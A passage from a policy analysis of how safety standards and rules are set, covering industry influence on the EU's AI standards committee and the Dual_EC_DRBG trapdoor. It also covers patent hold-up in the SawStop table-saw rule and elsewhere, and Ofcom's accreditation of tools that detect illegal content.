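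The label "independent" is a bigger problem. A freelance consultant could reasonably tick it, while Corporate Europe Observatory would count the same person under consultancies. If all 24 consultants in its sample had called themselves independent, the corporate share would be 54 out of 143, or 38 per cent, and everyone else would make up 62 per cent. The two figures could therefore describe much the same committee and differ mostly in how they classify consultants. The right classification depends on who pays the consultants, which they do not have to disclose. Several insiders said that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office.

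The Commission's earlier statement fits the campaigners' count better. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants", though it had no official statistics at the time.

The national bodies hold the votes, which neither count measures. A few publish lists of their AI committee members. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French committee and civil society 4 per cent. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry. The British standards body, BSI, still takes part in European standards work after Brexit, and only 2 of the 89 members of its committee came from civil society. These lists are better evidence than LinkedIn profiles because the bodies themselves publish them and they name the people who decide a country's position. However, they cover only three countries, and Corporate Europe Observatory,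 a campaign group, classified the members.

Companies also have different interests. More than half of the corporate representatives on the LinkedIn list worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones, and a German maker of medical devices may want the opposite of what Microsoft wants. The Commission argues that technical standards need industry's expertise and that companies are their main users. If the companies left, there would be fewer people to write the standards, and more are already needed. At the Copenhagen plenary, Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical experts, and the team writing the dataset standard was asking for more contributions.

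### Paying for the other seats

Under a 2012 regulation, the EU funds four organisations to represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small firms in standard-setting. The European Commission puts their average annual funding at €1.37 million for the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS, €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC and €1.65 million for Small Business Standards. The total, about €4.2 million a year, covers standards of every kind, from toys to construction products, so only part of it goes to AI. Separate grants pay for some individual experts to take part.

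The money has paid for substantial participation. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and ETUC and Small Business Standards lead groups of their own. ECOS mostly monitors the AI work without joining the technical discussions, although data centres use a lot of electricity and JTC 21 is preparing guidelines on AI's environmental impact.

Under the definition in CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024), everyone with a particular interest must be able to take part effectively, and the committee must give their concerns due consideration. The four funded organisations can argue for a clause in a working group, and the civil society participants who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory thought they were making a difference there. But the organisations cannot vote on the draft. To affect the vote, they would have to persuade national committees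 one by one, and the British committee has only two civil society members to help them.

### The October 2025 shortcut

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to shorten the slow process of writing standards by consensus. They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the texts "for information and final comments", and the public enquiry would follow as usual. If the enquiry went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard.

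The drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the most contested subjects. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a briefing by the law firm CMS, reports that several committee members warned the plan could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, and that some of the drafters thought it likely to seriously harm standardisation.

CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that it had consulted the four funded organisations. It added that the working groups would still see each draft and anyone could comment during the enquiry. The Commission supported the decision at the Copenhagen plenary.

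The reply does not fully answer the objection, because the shortcut delays corrections. Ordinarily, a trade union that finds a loophole in the bias standard during the enquiry can get it closed before publication. Under the shortcut, JTC 21 would publish the text with the loophole and close it in the next version, and companies might rely on the flawed text until then. The Commission has promised to assess each draft before its enquiry, which should catch some errors, but this makes a few officials responsible for checks that the whole committee used to do.

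The working group on risk management had already set aside contributions on particular risks to finish its main text sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026 in a separate catalogue. The shortcut was meant to make the standards available by the end of 2026, but by early December only EN 18286 was available.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's working papers, make consultants name their clients and ensure a better balance of interests. Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she put thirteen questions to the Commission and asked to inspect documents, including a list of members and their employers.

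The European Commission, which was overseeing the committee's balance, answered in February 2026 that it held no documents showing whom the experts worked for. It also argued that the Court of Justice's ruling on access to standards does not cover drafts and minutes, because they do not become part of EU law unless the Commission cites the finished standard. It said that releasing them earlier would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

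Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not satisfied with the level of transparency. In April 2026 her *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* noted that the Court had taken no position on papers from the drafting process. She asked for a meeting about whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

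The complainant mainly proposed applying rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that such a requirement would shut out every company that sells AI. That is a good reason not to copy the rules whole, but publishing employers' names would exclude nobody. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how publishing them would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model, though a list of employers would hardly hurt sales of standards.

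Anjinho issued her decision on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve more of civil society. She still encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures, and made a series of suggestions on how to do so.

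The Ombudsman's finding clears the Commission but does not cover CEN and CENELEC, because she investigates only EU bodies. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, so the decision does not oblige anyone to reveal who employs JTC 21's experts.

The Commission had already proposed a revision of the EU's standardisation rules that could go further. It would require European and national standards bodies to ensure that small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities can take part, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. It would also add transparency duties and cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. The October shortcut suggests that these aims will sometimes conflict. Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal.

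### A hidden interest in a security standard

Critics of JTC 21 fear that a participant could write a private interest into a standard without outsiders noticing. In the best-documented case of this kind, the public standards body NIST approved four methods in 2006 for generating the random numbers that encryption relies on. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had promoted one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG.

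A generator of this kind keeps a secret number, called its state, and uses it to produce output that should look random. Dual_EC_DRBG works with two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on the curve by a whole number to get another point is easy, but finding the multiplier from the result is practically impossible. If the state is s, the generator computes sQ and releases most of that point's x-coordinate as output. It then computes sP, whose x-coordinate becomes the next state.

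The generator is unsafe if whoever chose the two points, P and Q, knows a number d such that P = dQ. That person can take one block of output, work out the point sQ and multiply it by d. Since d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, the result reveals the next state, and with it all later output. The generator omits 16 bits of each x-coordinate from its output, but that leaves only about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can try quickly. Anyone without d sees nothing wrong and cannot prove that somebody else has it.

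The people drafting the standard had a warning in 2004, when a NIST cryptographer asked a colleague on the project where the constant Q came from. According to emails that later became public, the colleague replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key, that the NSA had rejected another way of generating it, and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. Outside cryptographers then found a separate statistical flaw in the draft, but NIST published the method anyway. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, explained the possible trapdoor at a conference, without accusing anyone of planting it.

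The simplest protection against the trapdoor was for developers to generate their own points, but products that needed certification under FIPS 140-2, the US government's scheme for cryptographic products, had to use the published ones.

The method was also very slow, so few developers had a technical reason to choose it. RSA Security, a leading encryption company, still made it the default in its BSAFE toolkit before NIST had approved it. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that set this default, and had then cited the method's early use to win NIST's approval. RSA denied making a secret contract to put a generator it knew was flawed into its products.

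By then the New York Times had reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had written the standard and eventually become its sole editor. NIST advised against using the method in September 2013 and dropped it from its draft guidance in April 2014, more than six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk. People can also exploit a trapdoor they did not build. In 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used Dual_EC_DRBG with a different Q from the standard's. Researchers found that an intruder had replaced Juniper's Q with another, which would let anyone who knew the matching number decrypt customers' traffic.

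The comparison with JTC 21 is imperfect, because NIST is a public body and the hidden interest was a government's. NIST had also published its drafts and invited comments, as the critics want from JTC 21. This let outsiders find the flaw but did not oblige anyone to fix it, and the flaw survived for years. Committees keep records like the 2004 exchange about Q to themselves, but publishing that one would have alerted outsiders three years earlier.

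NIST asked a panel of outside experts to review its work. In July 2014 the panel advised it to hire more cryptographers so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it where necessary. In 2016 NIST published a formal process for developing its cryptographic standards, with transparency, openness and balance among its principles. NIST still consults the NSA, as US law requires.

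## Patents on a required safety technology

The NSA apparently promoted Dual_EC_DRBG to gain access to secrets. Companies that push a technology into a standard more often want royalties. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, normally for twenty years from the filing date. If a standard requires the invention, everyone who follows the standard must license the patent or infringe it. Lawyers call such a patent standard-essential. A safety rule can have the same effect without a standard if the patented technology is the only way to comply.

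### How a rule raises the price of a licence

Suppose a company called Brandt Tools sells 5,000 table saws a year and wants to add a device that stops the blade when it touches skin. Two devices work equally well. Device A is patented. Anyone can use device B without a licence, but its parts cost $6 more per saw. Brandt will therefore pay at most $6 per saw, or $30,000 a year, for a licence to A, because above that price B is cheaper.

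Brandt takes a one-year licence to A and spends $700,000 on redesigning its saw and retooling the factory. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) puts such costs at $100,000 to $700,000 per model. The next year the patent owner raises its price. Brandt can still move to B, but it would have to spend another $700,000 on redesign and retooling, or $28 per saw over the 25,000 saws it expects to sell in five years. With the $6 for B's parts, leaving A would cost Brandt $34 per saw, so the owner can charge up to $34 for an invention that was worth $6 to Brandt a year earlier, a problem economists call hold-up.

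A safety rule can let a patent owner charge more for the same device. If every saw must stop on contact with skin and only device A passes the official test, competition from device B no longer limits the price of a licence for A. If Brandt, a saw maker, earns $60 on each saw before paying for the licence, the patent owner can charge almost $60 per saw before Brandt stops making saws.

Brandt could have protected itself by signing a long licence at a fixed price before it retooled. But companies sometimes don't know a patent exists, or the rule comes before they have negotiated a licence. Inventors face the opposite risk, known as hold-out, when manufacturers use an invention without paying because they expect lawsuits to be slow. Any defence against hold-up therefore has to still pay inventors fairly.

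### Disclosure, licensing promises and injunctions

Standards bodies mostly try to learn about patents early enough for a committee to choose a different technology. ISO, IEC and ITU, which have shared a common patent policy since 2007, ask participants to report any patent or pending application they know of that the standard might require, whether their own or someone else's. Participants don't have to search for patents. The owner then declares whether it will license everyone for free, license everyone on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms (possibly for a fee), or do neither. If it will do neither, the standard may not include anything that depends on the patent. CEN and CENELEC have much the same policy.

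The second option is a promise to license the patent on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. Standards bodies leave the parties to negotiate the price. Motorola had made such promises for its patents on Wi-Fi and the H.264 video standard. In 2010 it asked Microsoft for 2.25 per cent of the price of products that used them, which Microsoft estimated at more than $4 billion a year. In 2013 a federal judge set rates that came to about $1.8 million a year. He tried to exclude the value that the patents had gained from being in the standards. The same approach in Brandt's case would bring the price back towards $6. Microsoft was able to enforce Motorola's promise, but doing so took years in court.

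A promise to license patents royalty-free avoids disputes over price. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes the web's main standards, requires this promise from companies that take part in its working groups. But companies with valuable patents may stay out of the groups, and the promise would not bind them.

Hold-up also depends on whether the patent owner can stop sales. Since the Supreme Court's *eBay* ruling in 2006, US courts no longer automatically grant an injunction to a patent owner who wins. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in *Huawei v ZTE* (2015) that an owner who has made a FRAND promise must warn the user and offer a licence before seeking an injunction. But *eBay* does not bind the US International Trade Commission (USITC), which can still ban imports of infringing products. In 2013 it banned some older iPhones and iPads over a Samsung patent that carried a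 FRAND promise, but the Obama administration vetoed the ban. A veto is much less likely when the owner has made no such promise.

Some laws allow compulsory licences. Under the US Clean Air Act, a court can order a patent owner to license a technology that companies need to meet certain emission limits, if the companies have no reasonable alternative and refusing to license it would substantially reduce competition. The government has rarely, if ever, used this power. US product safety law gives the Consumer Product Safety Commission no similar power.

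### How disclosure failed in the memory-chip committee

The best-known failure to disclose involves Rambus, a California chip designer. In the early 1990s it joined a committee of JEDEC, the industry body that sets standards for memory chips. Rambus had filed a broad patent application in 1990. While it sat on the committee, it amended its pending claims to cover features the other members were discussing, without telling them. It left the committee in 1996. Around 2000, after manufacturers had built their production around the JEDEC standards, Rambus began to demand royalties and sue those who refused.

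The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition authority, ruled in 2006 that Rambus had gained a monopoly by deceiving the committee. A federal appeals court overturned the ruling in 2008 because the FTC had not shown that JEDEC would have chosen another technology if Rambus had disclosed its patent interests. JEDEC might only have asked for a FRAND promise, and in the court's view, avoiding such a promise and therefore charging more does not by itself break monopoly law. The court also doubted that JEDEC's rules had clearly required disclosure. In 2003, another appeals court had criticised the rules for their "staggering lack of defining details".

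Rambus's 2009 settlement with the European Commission gave European manufacturers and buyers some relief. For five years, Rambus would charge no royalties on the two older standards and at most 1.5 per cent on the later ones. The ISO, IEC and ITU patent policy is clearer than JEDEC's was, but it also relies on good faith. A participant who doesn't disclose a patent may face no penalty until the industry has already committed to the standard.

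Disclosure rules also bind only the members of a committee. In the early 1990s the oil company Unocal told California's air regulator that its research on cleaner petrol was not proprietary, while it was seeking a patent on such fuels. The regulator adopted rules that overlapped with the patent, and refiners spent billions of dollars to comply. Unocal then claimed 5.75 cents a gallon. It stopped enforcing the patents only in 2005, under a settlement with the FTC.

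### SawStop and the table saw rule

SawStop openly asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) for a rule that its own patented technology could meet, and the next twenty-two years are unusually well documented. *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard* (Adler, 2017), written by a commissioner who supported the rule, describes the invention. In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent attorney with a doctorate in physics, put a small voltage on a saw blade. When skin touches the blade, the current changes and a brake jams a block of aluminium into the teeth. The blade stops in less than five milliseconds, so the user gets a small cut instead of losing a finger.

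Gass first tried to license the brake to saw manufacturers for 8 per cent of each saw's wholesale price, but they turned it down. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reports that most thought it too expensive and feared being liable if it failed. In April 2003 Gass and his colleagues petitioned the CPSC to require such protection on all table saws, and in November 2004 they began to sell their own. Pro Remodeler's *SawStop Antitrust Lawsuit Gets Supreme Court Boost* reports that SawStop sued the large manufacturers years later, alleging that they had colluded not to license the technology, but no court found that they had.

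Once SawStop had customers of its own, it became reluctant to license its technology. *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* (Stuart, 2024) quotes letters that a competitor, Grizzly, submitted to the CPSC. In 2011 Gass told Grizzly that its royalties would bring in less than SawStop could earn by selling the same saws itself. He advised Grizzly to press the CPSC for a rule, after which SawStop would offer non-discriminatory licences to everyone. In 2023 SawStop's chief executive wrote, "I don't see a licensing agreement in our near future." Grizzly chose which letters to publish, but their reasoning makes commercial sense. A rule would have let SawStop sell licences to a whole industry that had to buy them, instead of having to choose between selling a saw and selling a licence.

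Bosch designed its own system, the REAXX, which used an explosive charge to push the blade below the table. CPSC staff tested both saws by moving an artificial finger into the spinning blade at one metre per second. SawStop's cuts were between 1.5 and 2.8 millimetres deep and Bosch's between 1.8 and 2.5, all under the 3.5-millimetre limit the agency wanted to set. But SawStop had complained to the USITC, where a judge found that Bosch infringed two of its patents but not two others. The trade commission banned imports of the saw in January 2017. About three and a half months later, the CPSC published its proposed limit, which the banned saw had met in the agency's own tests. The companies settled in 2018, but Bosch later said it had no current plans to return to the US market with the technology.

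CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2017) proposed a performance rule. In response to worried commenters, it said manufacturers could detect a hand in any way they liked, from heat to ultrasound, but conceded that any system that sensed the properties of a human finger and reacted might infringe one of SawStop's more than 100 patents. A performance rule lets engineers choose a technique only if no single party holds patents on every technique that works.

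### What the rule would have cost

In 2017 CPSC staff estimated that total royalties at the 8 per cent rate SawStop had pledged to charge would be $30 million to $35 million a year. The CPSC's majority was content to rely on the pledge, and Adler argued against demanding a FRAND commitment as well. He wrote that the agency had no legal power to require one, that negotiations could take years, and that the agency would lose the fixed fee on which it had based its calculations.

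The fixed fee disappeared after the German company TTS bought SawStop in 2017. According to Feldman (2023), *COPF Letter to TTS and SawStop*, TTS's North American chief executive told the CPSC in 2019 that the company would work out a licensing structure only once doing so no longer looked futile. *Saw Hearing Shows Need to Sharpen CPSC Regulatory Tools*, by the law firm OFW Law, says the technology's owner would not make an enforceable commitment before a final rule. By the time of its 2023 proposal, the CPSC said it could not estimate the royalty.

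The 2023 proposal estimated that medically treated blade injuries numbered 49,176 a year and cost $3.97 billion, including pain and suffering. Amputations made up about 9 per cent of the injuries but more than half of the cost. The table compares the CPSC's 2023 estimates for each type of saw with its staff's 2017 estimates of royalties, which Adler reports.

| Type of saw | Injury costs over the saw's life | Cost of the rule per saw, without royalties | Royalty at 8 per cent |
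|---|---|---|---|
| Bench (portable) | $3,503 | $338 to $1,210 | $37 to $57 |
| Contractor | $5,750 | $531 to $1,376 | $99 to $136 |
| Cabinet | $12,865 | $576 to $1,276 | $187 to $223 |

The agency expected net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. It seems to have calculated these totals as if the rule would prevent every injury, although elsewhere in the proposal it assumed that the rule would prevent 90 per cent of the cost of injuries. At 90 per cent, the same calculation gives about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion, which is still a strong case for the rule.

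The weaker point is how many injuries manufacturers would have prevented without the rule. Since 2010 a voluntary standard has required better blade guards. The CPSC's study of injuries in 2017 found the risk about seven times higher on saws that did not meet that standard. Yet hospital emergency departments treated roughly 30,000 blade injuries a year from 2010 to 2021, with no downward trend even as more saws had the new guards. The CPSC conceded that if the study is right and the trend is misleading, the rule's net benefit might have been slightly negative.

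The CPSC followed standard economics in leaving royalties out of these sums, because they move money from saw buyers to a patent owner without using up resources. The table suggests that the omission mattered little to the safety case, since the benefits would still have exceeded the costs if the royalty on a bench saw had been $285, five times the highest estimate. But royalties would have decided which manufacturers survived. Seven of the 23 companies selling table saws in the United States were small, and most of them would have had to license from a competitor, with no certainty of acceptable terms. The SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that speaks for small businesses, predicted in its *Comment Letter CPSC Table Saws* (2024) that most, if not all, small manufacturers would leave the market.

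Stanley Black & Decker asked the CPSC to require a FRAND promise before issuing any rule. It also objected to the 8 per cent rate because SawStop charged it on the whole saw, not on the brake. Microsoft had raised the same objection to Motorola's royalty. On a bench saw, SawStop's royalty came to $37 to $57, at least half of the $58 to $74 that the extra parts cost.

### One patent out of a hundred

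In October 2023 the CPSC voted 3 to 1 to publish the revised proposal. The dissenter, Peter Feldman, argued that the agency risked creating a monopoly and did not know the status of most of the patents. In February 2024 SawStop offered to give the public one of its patents, US Patent 9,724,840, on the day a rule took effect. SawStop's chief executive said in the announcement, published by Industry Today, that opponents had called this patent their key obstacle. At a CPSC hearing he said, "We are not a gatekeeper," and declined to promise licences for the other patents, calling the topic moot.

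On 14 May SawStop sued Felder, an Austrian company whose system the CPSC had cited as evidence of competition. Felder's saw senses an approaching hand through an electric field and uses magnets to pull the blade down before contact. The suit involved three other patents. Patsnap's *SawStop vs. Felder KG* lists one of them as number 7,225,712, apparently the '712 patent that the trade judge had found Bosch did not infringe. A week later, Feldman and Dziak (2024) responded in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* that SawStop was "very much a gatekeeper". The parties settled on confidential terms by the end of July, so no court ruled on whether Felder had infringed.

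Supporters of the rule had good answers to some of these objections. Felder had built its system without SawStop's help, and Altendorf also sells saws with its own hand-protection system. But Felder's system was available only on a sliding saw that cost more than $25,000, while about four in five table saws sold are bench saws. Some of SawStop's patents had already expired, and the CPSC planned to wait three years before enforcing the rule to give manufacturers time to find alternatives. Opponents replied that other SawStop patents would block competitors for nearly another decade.

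Commissioner Richard Trumka also suspected that the large manufacturers already had their own technology. His statement in CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2023) refers to a joint venture of Bosch, Hitachi, Stanley Black & Decker and Techtronic that had apparently produced a working system. He thought they might be holding it back because selling a safer saw could expose them to lawsuits over their other saws. The manufacturers had also voted down the same kind of protection in the voluntary standard in 2015 and 2016. They complained about patent hold-up, but they had turned down a licence when no rule required one.

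Feldman became acting chairman of the CPSC in 2025. On 20 August the agency announced that it would drop the table saw rule along with several unrelated ones, and the formal withdrawal took effect on 29 September. In the announcement (CPSC, 2025), Feldman objected to rules that "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". Because the new leadership dropped unrelated rules on the same day, the patents can't be the whole explanation, but they did supply the strongest argument against the table saw rule. SawStop could have removed much of that argument at any point after 2003 by making a binding promise to license the patents at 8 per cent.

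### Patents on AI safety measures

So far, there is no public record of a patent delaying or weakening an AI safety rule. Patents exist on several measures that lawmakers require or are likely to require, but none is known to dominate its field as SawStop's patents did.

Watermarking hides a detectable signal in AI-generated content. The American company Digimarc has patented digital watermarks since the 1990s, and although its earliest patents have expired, it holds hundreds of others. Google released its watermark for AI-generated text, SynthID Text, as open-source code in 2024 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The licence covers any Google patents that the code needs, but a user who sues over the code loses that protection. Google has not released its watermarks for images, audio and video in the same way. A regulator that treated these watermarks as the benchmark would give Google some of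 the power SawStop would have had.

Provenance labels, which record where a file came from, are better protected against patent claims. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that writes the leading specification, works under royalty-free patent terms. One founding member, the photo-verification company Truepic, has held a US patent on authenticating photographs since 2016. The royalty-free terms cover members' patents that are needed to follow the specification, but companies outside the coalition have made no such commitment. ISO has taken up the specification as ISO 22144, and ISO's policy would allow an outside patent owner to ask for a reasonable fee.

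A legally required content filter has already led to a patent dispute. A US law of 1996 required television sets to include a V-chip, which lets parents block programmes by their ratings. Soundview, which owned a patent from 1985, sued the manufacturers in 2000. Several paid for licences before a court held in 2002 that the remaining defendants did not infringe. Newer filtering patents are hard to value. In 2016 the US appeals court for patents struck down claims on screening email but revived a patent on filtering internet content with settings for each user. The basic idea of using a program to sort acceptable from unacceptable content is too old to patent, so a patent owner would have to rely on a particular way of doing it.

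The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method uses a signal's travel time to estimate distance. The NSA's 2005 patent on using such delays to locate devices on a network has expired, but newer patents could still cover the secure circuits that would make the check hard to fake.

Most AI safety measures are software, which weakens patent owners' position in two ways. The Supreme Court held in 2014 that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer doesn't make it patentable. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the USITC's powers cover only physical goods, so the agency cannot block software that arrives electronically. The USITC could still ban imported chips, as it did Bosch's saw.

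The AI Act, however, could strengthen a patent owner's position. It asks providers to make their marks on AI-generated content interoperable as far as technically feasible, so that one company's detector can read another's mark. Interoperability tends to favour a single method, and Brandt's position became much worse once only one device would do. The CEN-CENELEC standards for high-risk AI carry less patent risk because EN 18286 and several of the drafts mostly prescribe procedures and records, which critics of the committee dislike but which are rarely patentable.

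Some developers have made their own pledges, such as OpenAI's promise to use its patents only defensively, except against those who harm the company or its users. The exception is so broad that a competitor would struggle to rely on the pledge when making plans, much as saw manufacturers struggled to rely on SawStop's.

The lack of disputes so far is weak evidence that none will come. Patent applications normally stay secret for eighteen months, and both of SawStop's settlements with competitors were confidential, so some licence payments would never become public. Patent owners also have a reason to wait until manufacturers have committed themselves, as Rambus did before it began to collect payments. The AI Act's duty to mark AI-generated content did not apply until August 2026.

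## Detection tools accredited by a regulator

Under the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom can order a service to use accredited technology to find terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. This lets Ofcom choose the tool, whereas a patent owner becomes a gatekeeper when a rule happens to require its invention.

Most of these tools are either matching tools or classifiers. A matching tool turns each uploaded image into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of known illegal images. It rarely flags legal images, but it misses any illegal image that isn't on the list. A classifier is an AI model trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely an image is to be illegal. It can find illegal images that no investigator has seen before, but it makes more mistakes.

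### From accuracy standards to an order

Larkpost, an invented photo-sharing app with private messaging, has a persistent problem with abuse images. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) sets out several things that must happen before Ofcom can order Larkpost to use a particular tool.

The UK government must first approve minimum standards of accuracy, on Ofcom's advice. It did this in *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), published on 4 September. Ofcom, or a body it appoints, then checks individual tools against the standards and accredits those that pass. Tool makers apply voluntarily.

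Ofcom must then commission a report on Larkpost from a "skilled person", an outside expert who advises on whether an order is justified and what it should require. If Ofcom still wants to go ahead, it sends Larkpost a Warning Notice, and the company can object. Ofcom must also weigh how much illegal content the app carries, what Larkpost already does about it, the effects on privacy, free expression and journalism, and whether something less intrusive would work. It can issue the order, called a Technology Notice, only after these steps.

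The order gives Larkpost a reasonable period to comply and can then stay in force for up to 36 months. Larkpost must make whatever changes to its app are needed for the tool to work effectively. For CSEA content the order can cover private messages, but for terrorism content it can cover only public posts. Ofcom's codes of practice, which are its general recommendations to services, are much less strict. A service need not follow a code if it can show that its own measures meet the legal duty, and a code cannot recommend scanning private messages.

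For CSEA content, Ofcom can instead order Larkpost to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find a tool that meets the minimum standards. Larkpost would choose its own supplier or engineers, and Ofcom would have to set a timetable that suits the company's size and the state of the technology. Ofcom would be less certain of getting a result, because Larkpost would only have a duty to try, but a best-endeavours order is the only kind of Technology Notice Ofcom can issue while its list of accredited tools is empty.

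### What a tool has to prove

The draft standards that Ofcom sent to the government in May 2026 rely on an audit in which tool makers answer questions about 16 objectives, grouped under technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. For each question an assessor awards 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, and nothing if the evidence is missing or appears misleading. The points become a score out of 100. A tool needs 80 for the objective on performance metrics, 40 for every other objective and 60 for each of the four groups.

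If five questions covered performance metrics, for example, a tool maker with four strong answers and one limited one would score 21 out of 25, or 84, and pass. With two limited answers, it would score 68 and fail. The draft also requires a weighted average of at least 60 across the four groups, but this requirement never changes the result, because a tool with at least 60 in every group already averages at least 60.

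The score grades the evidence that the tool maker has tested the tool thoroughly, found that it can detect the content and judged it suitable for its intended setting. A score of 80 does not mean that the tool is right 80 per cent of the time. The draft requires the tool maker to measure the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that the tool flags, but sets no maximum.

The omission matters because illegal images are rare. Suppose users upload 10 million images a day to Larkpost, and 100 of them are illegal. A classifier that finds 90 of the 100 and has a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would also flag about 10,000 harmless images. Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged images would be illegal, and human moderators would have to look through the rest. A fixed limit on false positives would be hard to choose, though, because a rate that is acceptable for a tool that only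 queues images for review might be reckless for one that reports users to the police.

Ofcom originally proposed, in its December 2024 *Technology notices consultation*, that tools that passed the audit could go on to independent performance testing. Ofcom or an outside assessor would have run all the tools in a category on the same images, which the tool makers had not seen. An audit can establish that a company tests its tool carefully, but a common test would also show which tools perform better.

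### The price of an independent test

Ofcom hired the consultancy PUBLIC to work out what each version of the scheme would involve. Between April and August 2025 PUBLIC interviewed 24 people and organisations, including government departments, tool makers and the operators of other accreditation schemes. It also collected seven survey responses on costs and reviewed similar schemes and past public contracts. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025) gives the results, which are PUBLIC's views, not Ofcom's.

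| | Audit only | Audit and independent testing |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up year | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £1.2 million to £9.3 million |
| Each later year | £146,000 to £628,000 | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

The high set-up estimates are nearly eight times the low ones, which is unsurprising because the survey had seven responses and the scheme's design was still undecided. Over a set-up year and four years of operation, independent testing would add £1.7 million on the low estimates and £9.4 million on the high ones. Most of the extra money would pay for secure computers, staff and lawful access to test images. The number of applicants, which PUBLIC put at 40 to 80 per period, would have little effect on anything except staffing.

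PUBLIC expected the scheme to take 6 to 14 months to set up and each accreditation to take 4 to 9 months. Counting from the publication of the standards in September 2026, the first tool would be accredited between July 2027 and August 2028. It could happen sooner, because Ofcom may have started preparing before September and an audit alone should take less time than an audit with testing.

Under the proposal, each accreditation would last four years, only a year longer than the longest Technology Notice, so an order issued two years after a tool's approval could outlast the approval. PUBLIC also raised the idea of tying accreditation to a particular version of a tool. A substantially changed version would need new approval before Ofcom could require it, while the old version stayed accredited. This would be awkward for classifiers, which their makers retrain to keep up with new material,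 including AI-generated images. Larkpost could be ordered to run last year's model while the vendor's other customers use this year's. In May 2026 Ofcom left the decision on how to treat updates to a later stage.

### Why Ofcom chose the audit

In May 2026 Ofcom advised the government against independent testing, citing cost and complexity. It was also worried that no tool would pass, which would leave it unable to order any service to use an accredited tool, so it tried to keep the standards "no higher than is necessary". But Ofcom accepted in the same assessment that if no tool met the standards, the likely reason would be that none was accurate enough, and that being unable to require one would then be in line with the Act. In that case, an empty list would be the right result. The better argument against testing is that a test with badly chosen images could reject good tools.

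Ofcom did tighten the audit. After the consultation it made every objective compulsory and raised the pass mark for performance metrics above the others.

Several organisations had argued for more standardised testing. The National Crime Agency, which leads British police work on online child abuse, thought that testing all tools on the same images, including real ones, could help build trust. Videntifier, which makes matching tools, wanted every matching tool to report its results against named industry databases or a standard test set. Ofcom replied that it would have no straightforward way to know whether a company had run such tests honestly or had processed the data to improve its results. The same problem applies to the tests that companies will now submit for the audit. A rule that gives no points for misleading evidence works only if the assessor notices that it is misleading.

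The platform X asked for continuous evaluation, including on X itself. Ofcom answered that it cannot know at the accreditation stage which service will have to use a tool. It will consider independent compatibility testing when it is dealing with a particular service, so some outside testing may return later. But testing whether one tool works with one app would not show whether a rival tool was more accurate.

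Big Brother Watch, the Internet Society and the Open Rights Group wanted accreditation to include a human rights assessment. Many respondents were particularly concerned about end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message. Scanning such messages would probably require software on the user's phone. Ofcom will consider rights and encryption when it decides on an order, because the effects depend on the service. This sequence is sensible, but a tool can be approved before anyone has assessed its use where it would do the most damage.

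The child protection charity Marie Collins Foundation had the opposite concern and questioned whether the proposed process was "unduly arduous". Tool makers may agree if accreditation earns them nothing. Those PUBLIC interviewed said they would apply only if it brought commercial benefits, such as credibility and an advantage in winning contracts. Ofcom needs companies to apply, but its draft standards warn that accreditation does not mean it has approved or endorsed a tool, which could weaken those benefits.

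### A technique or a product

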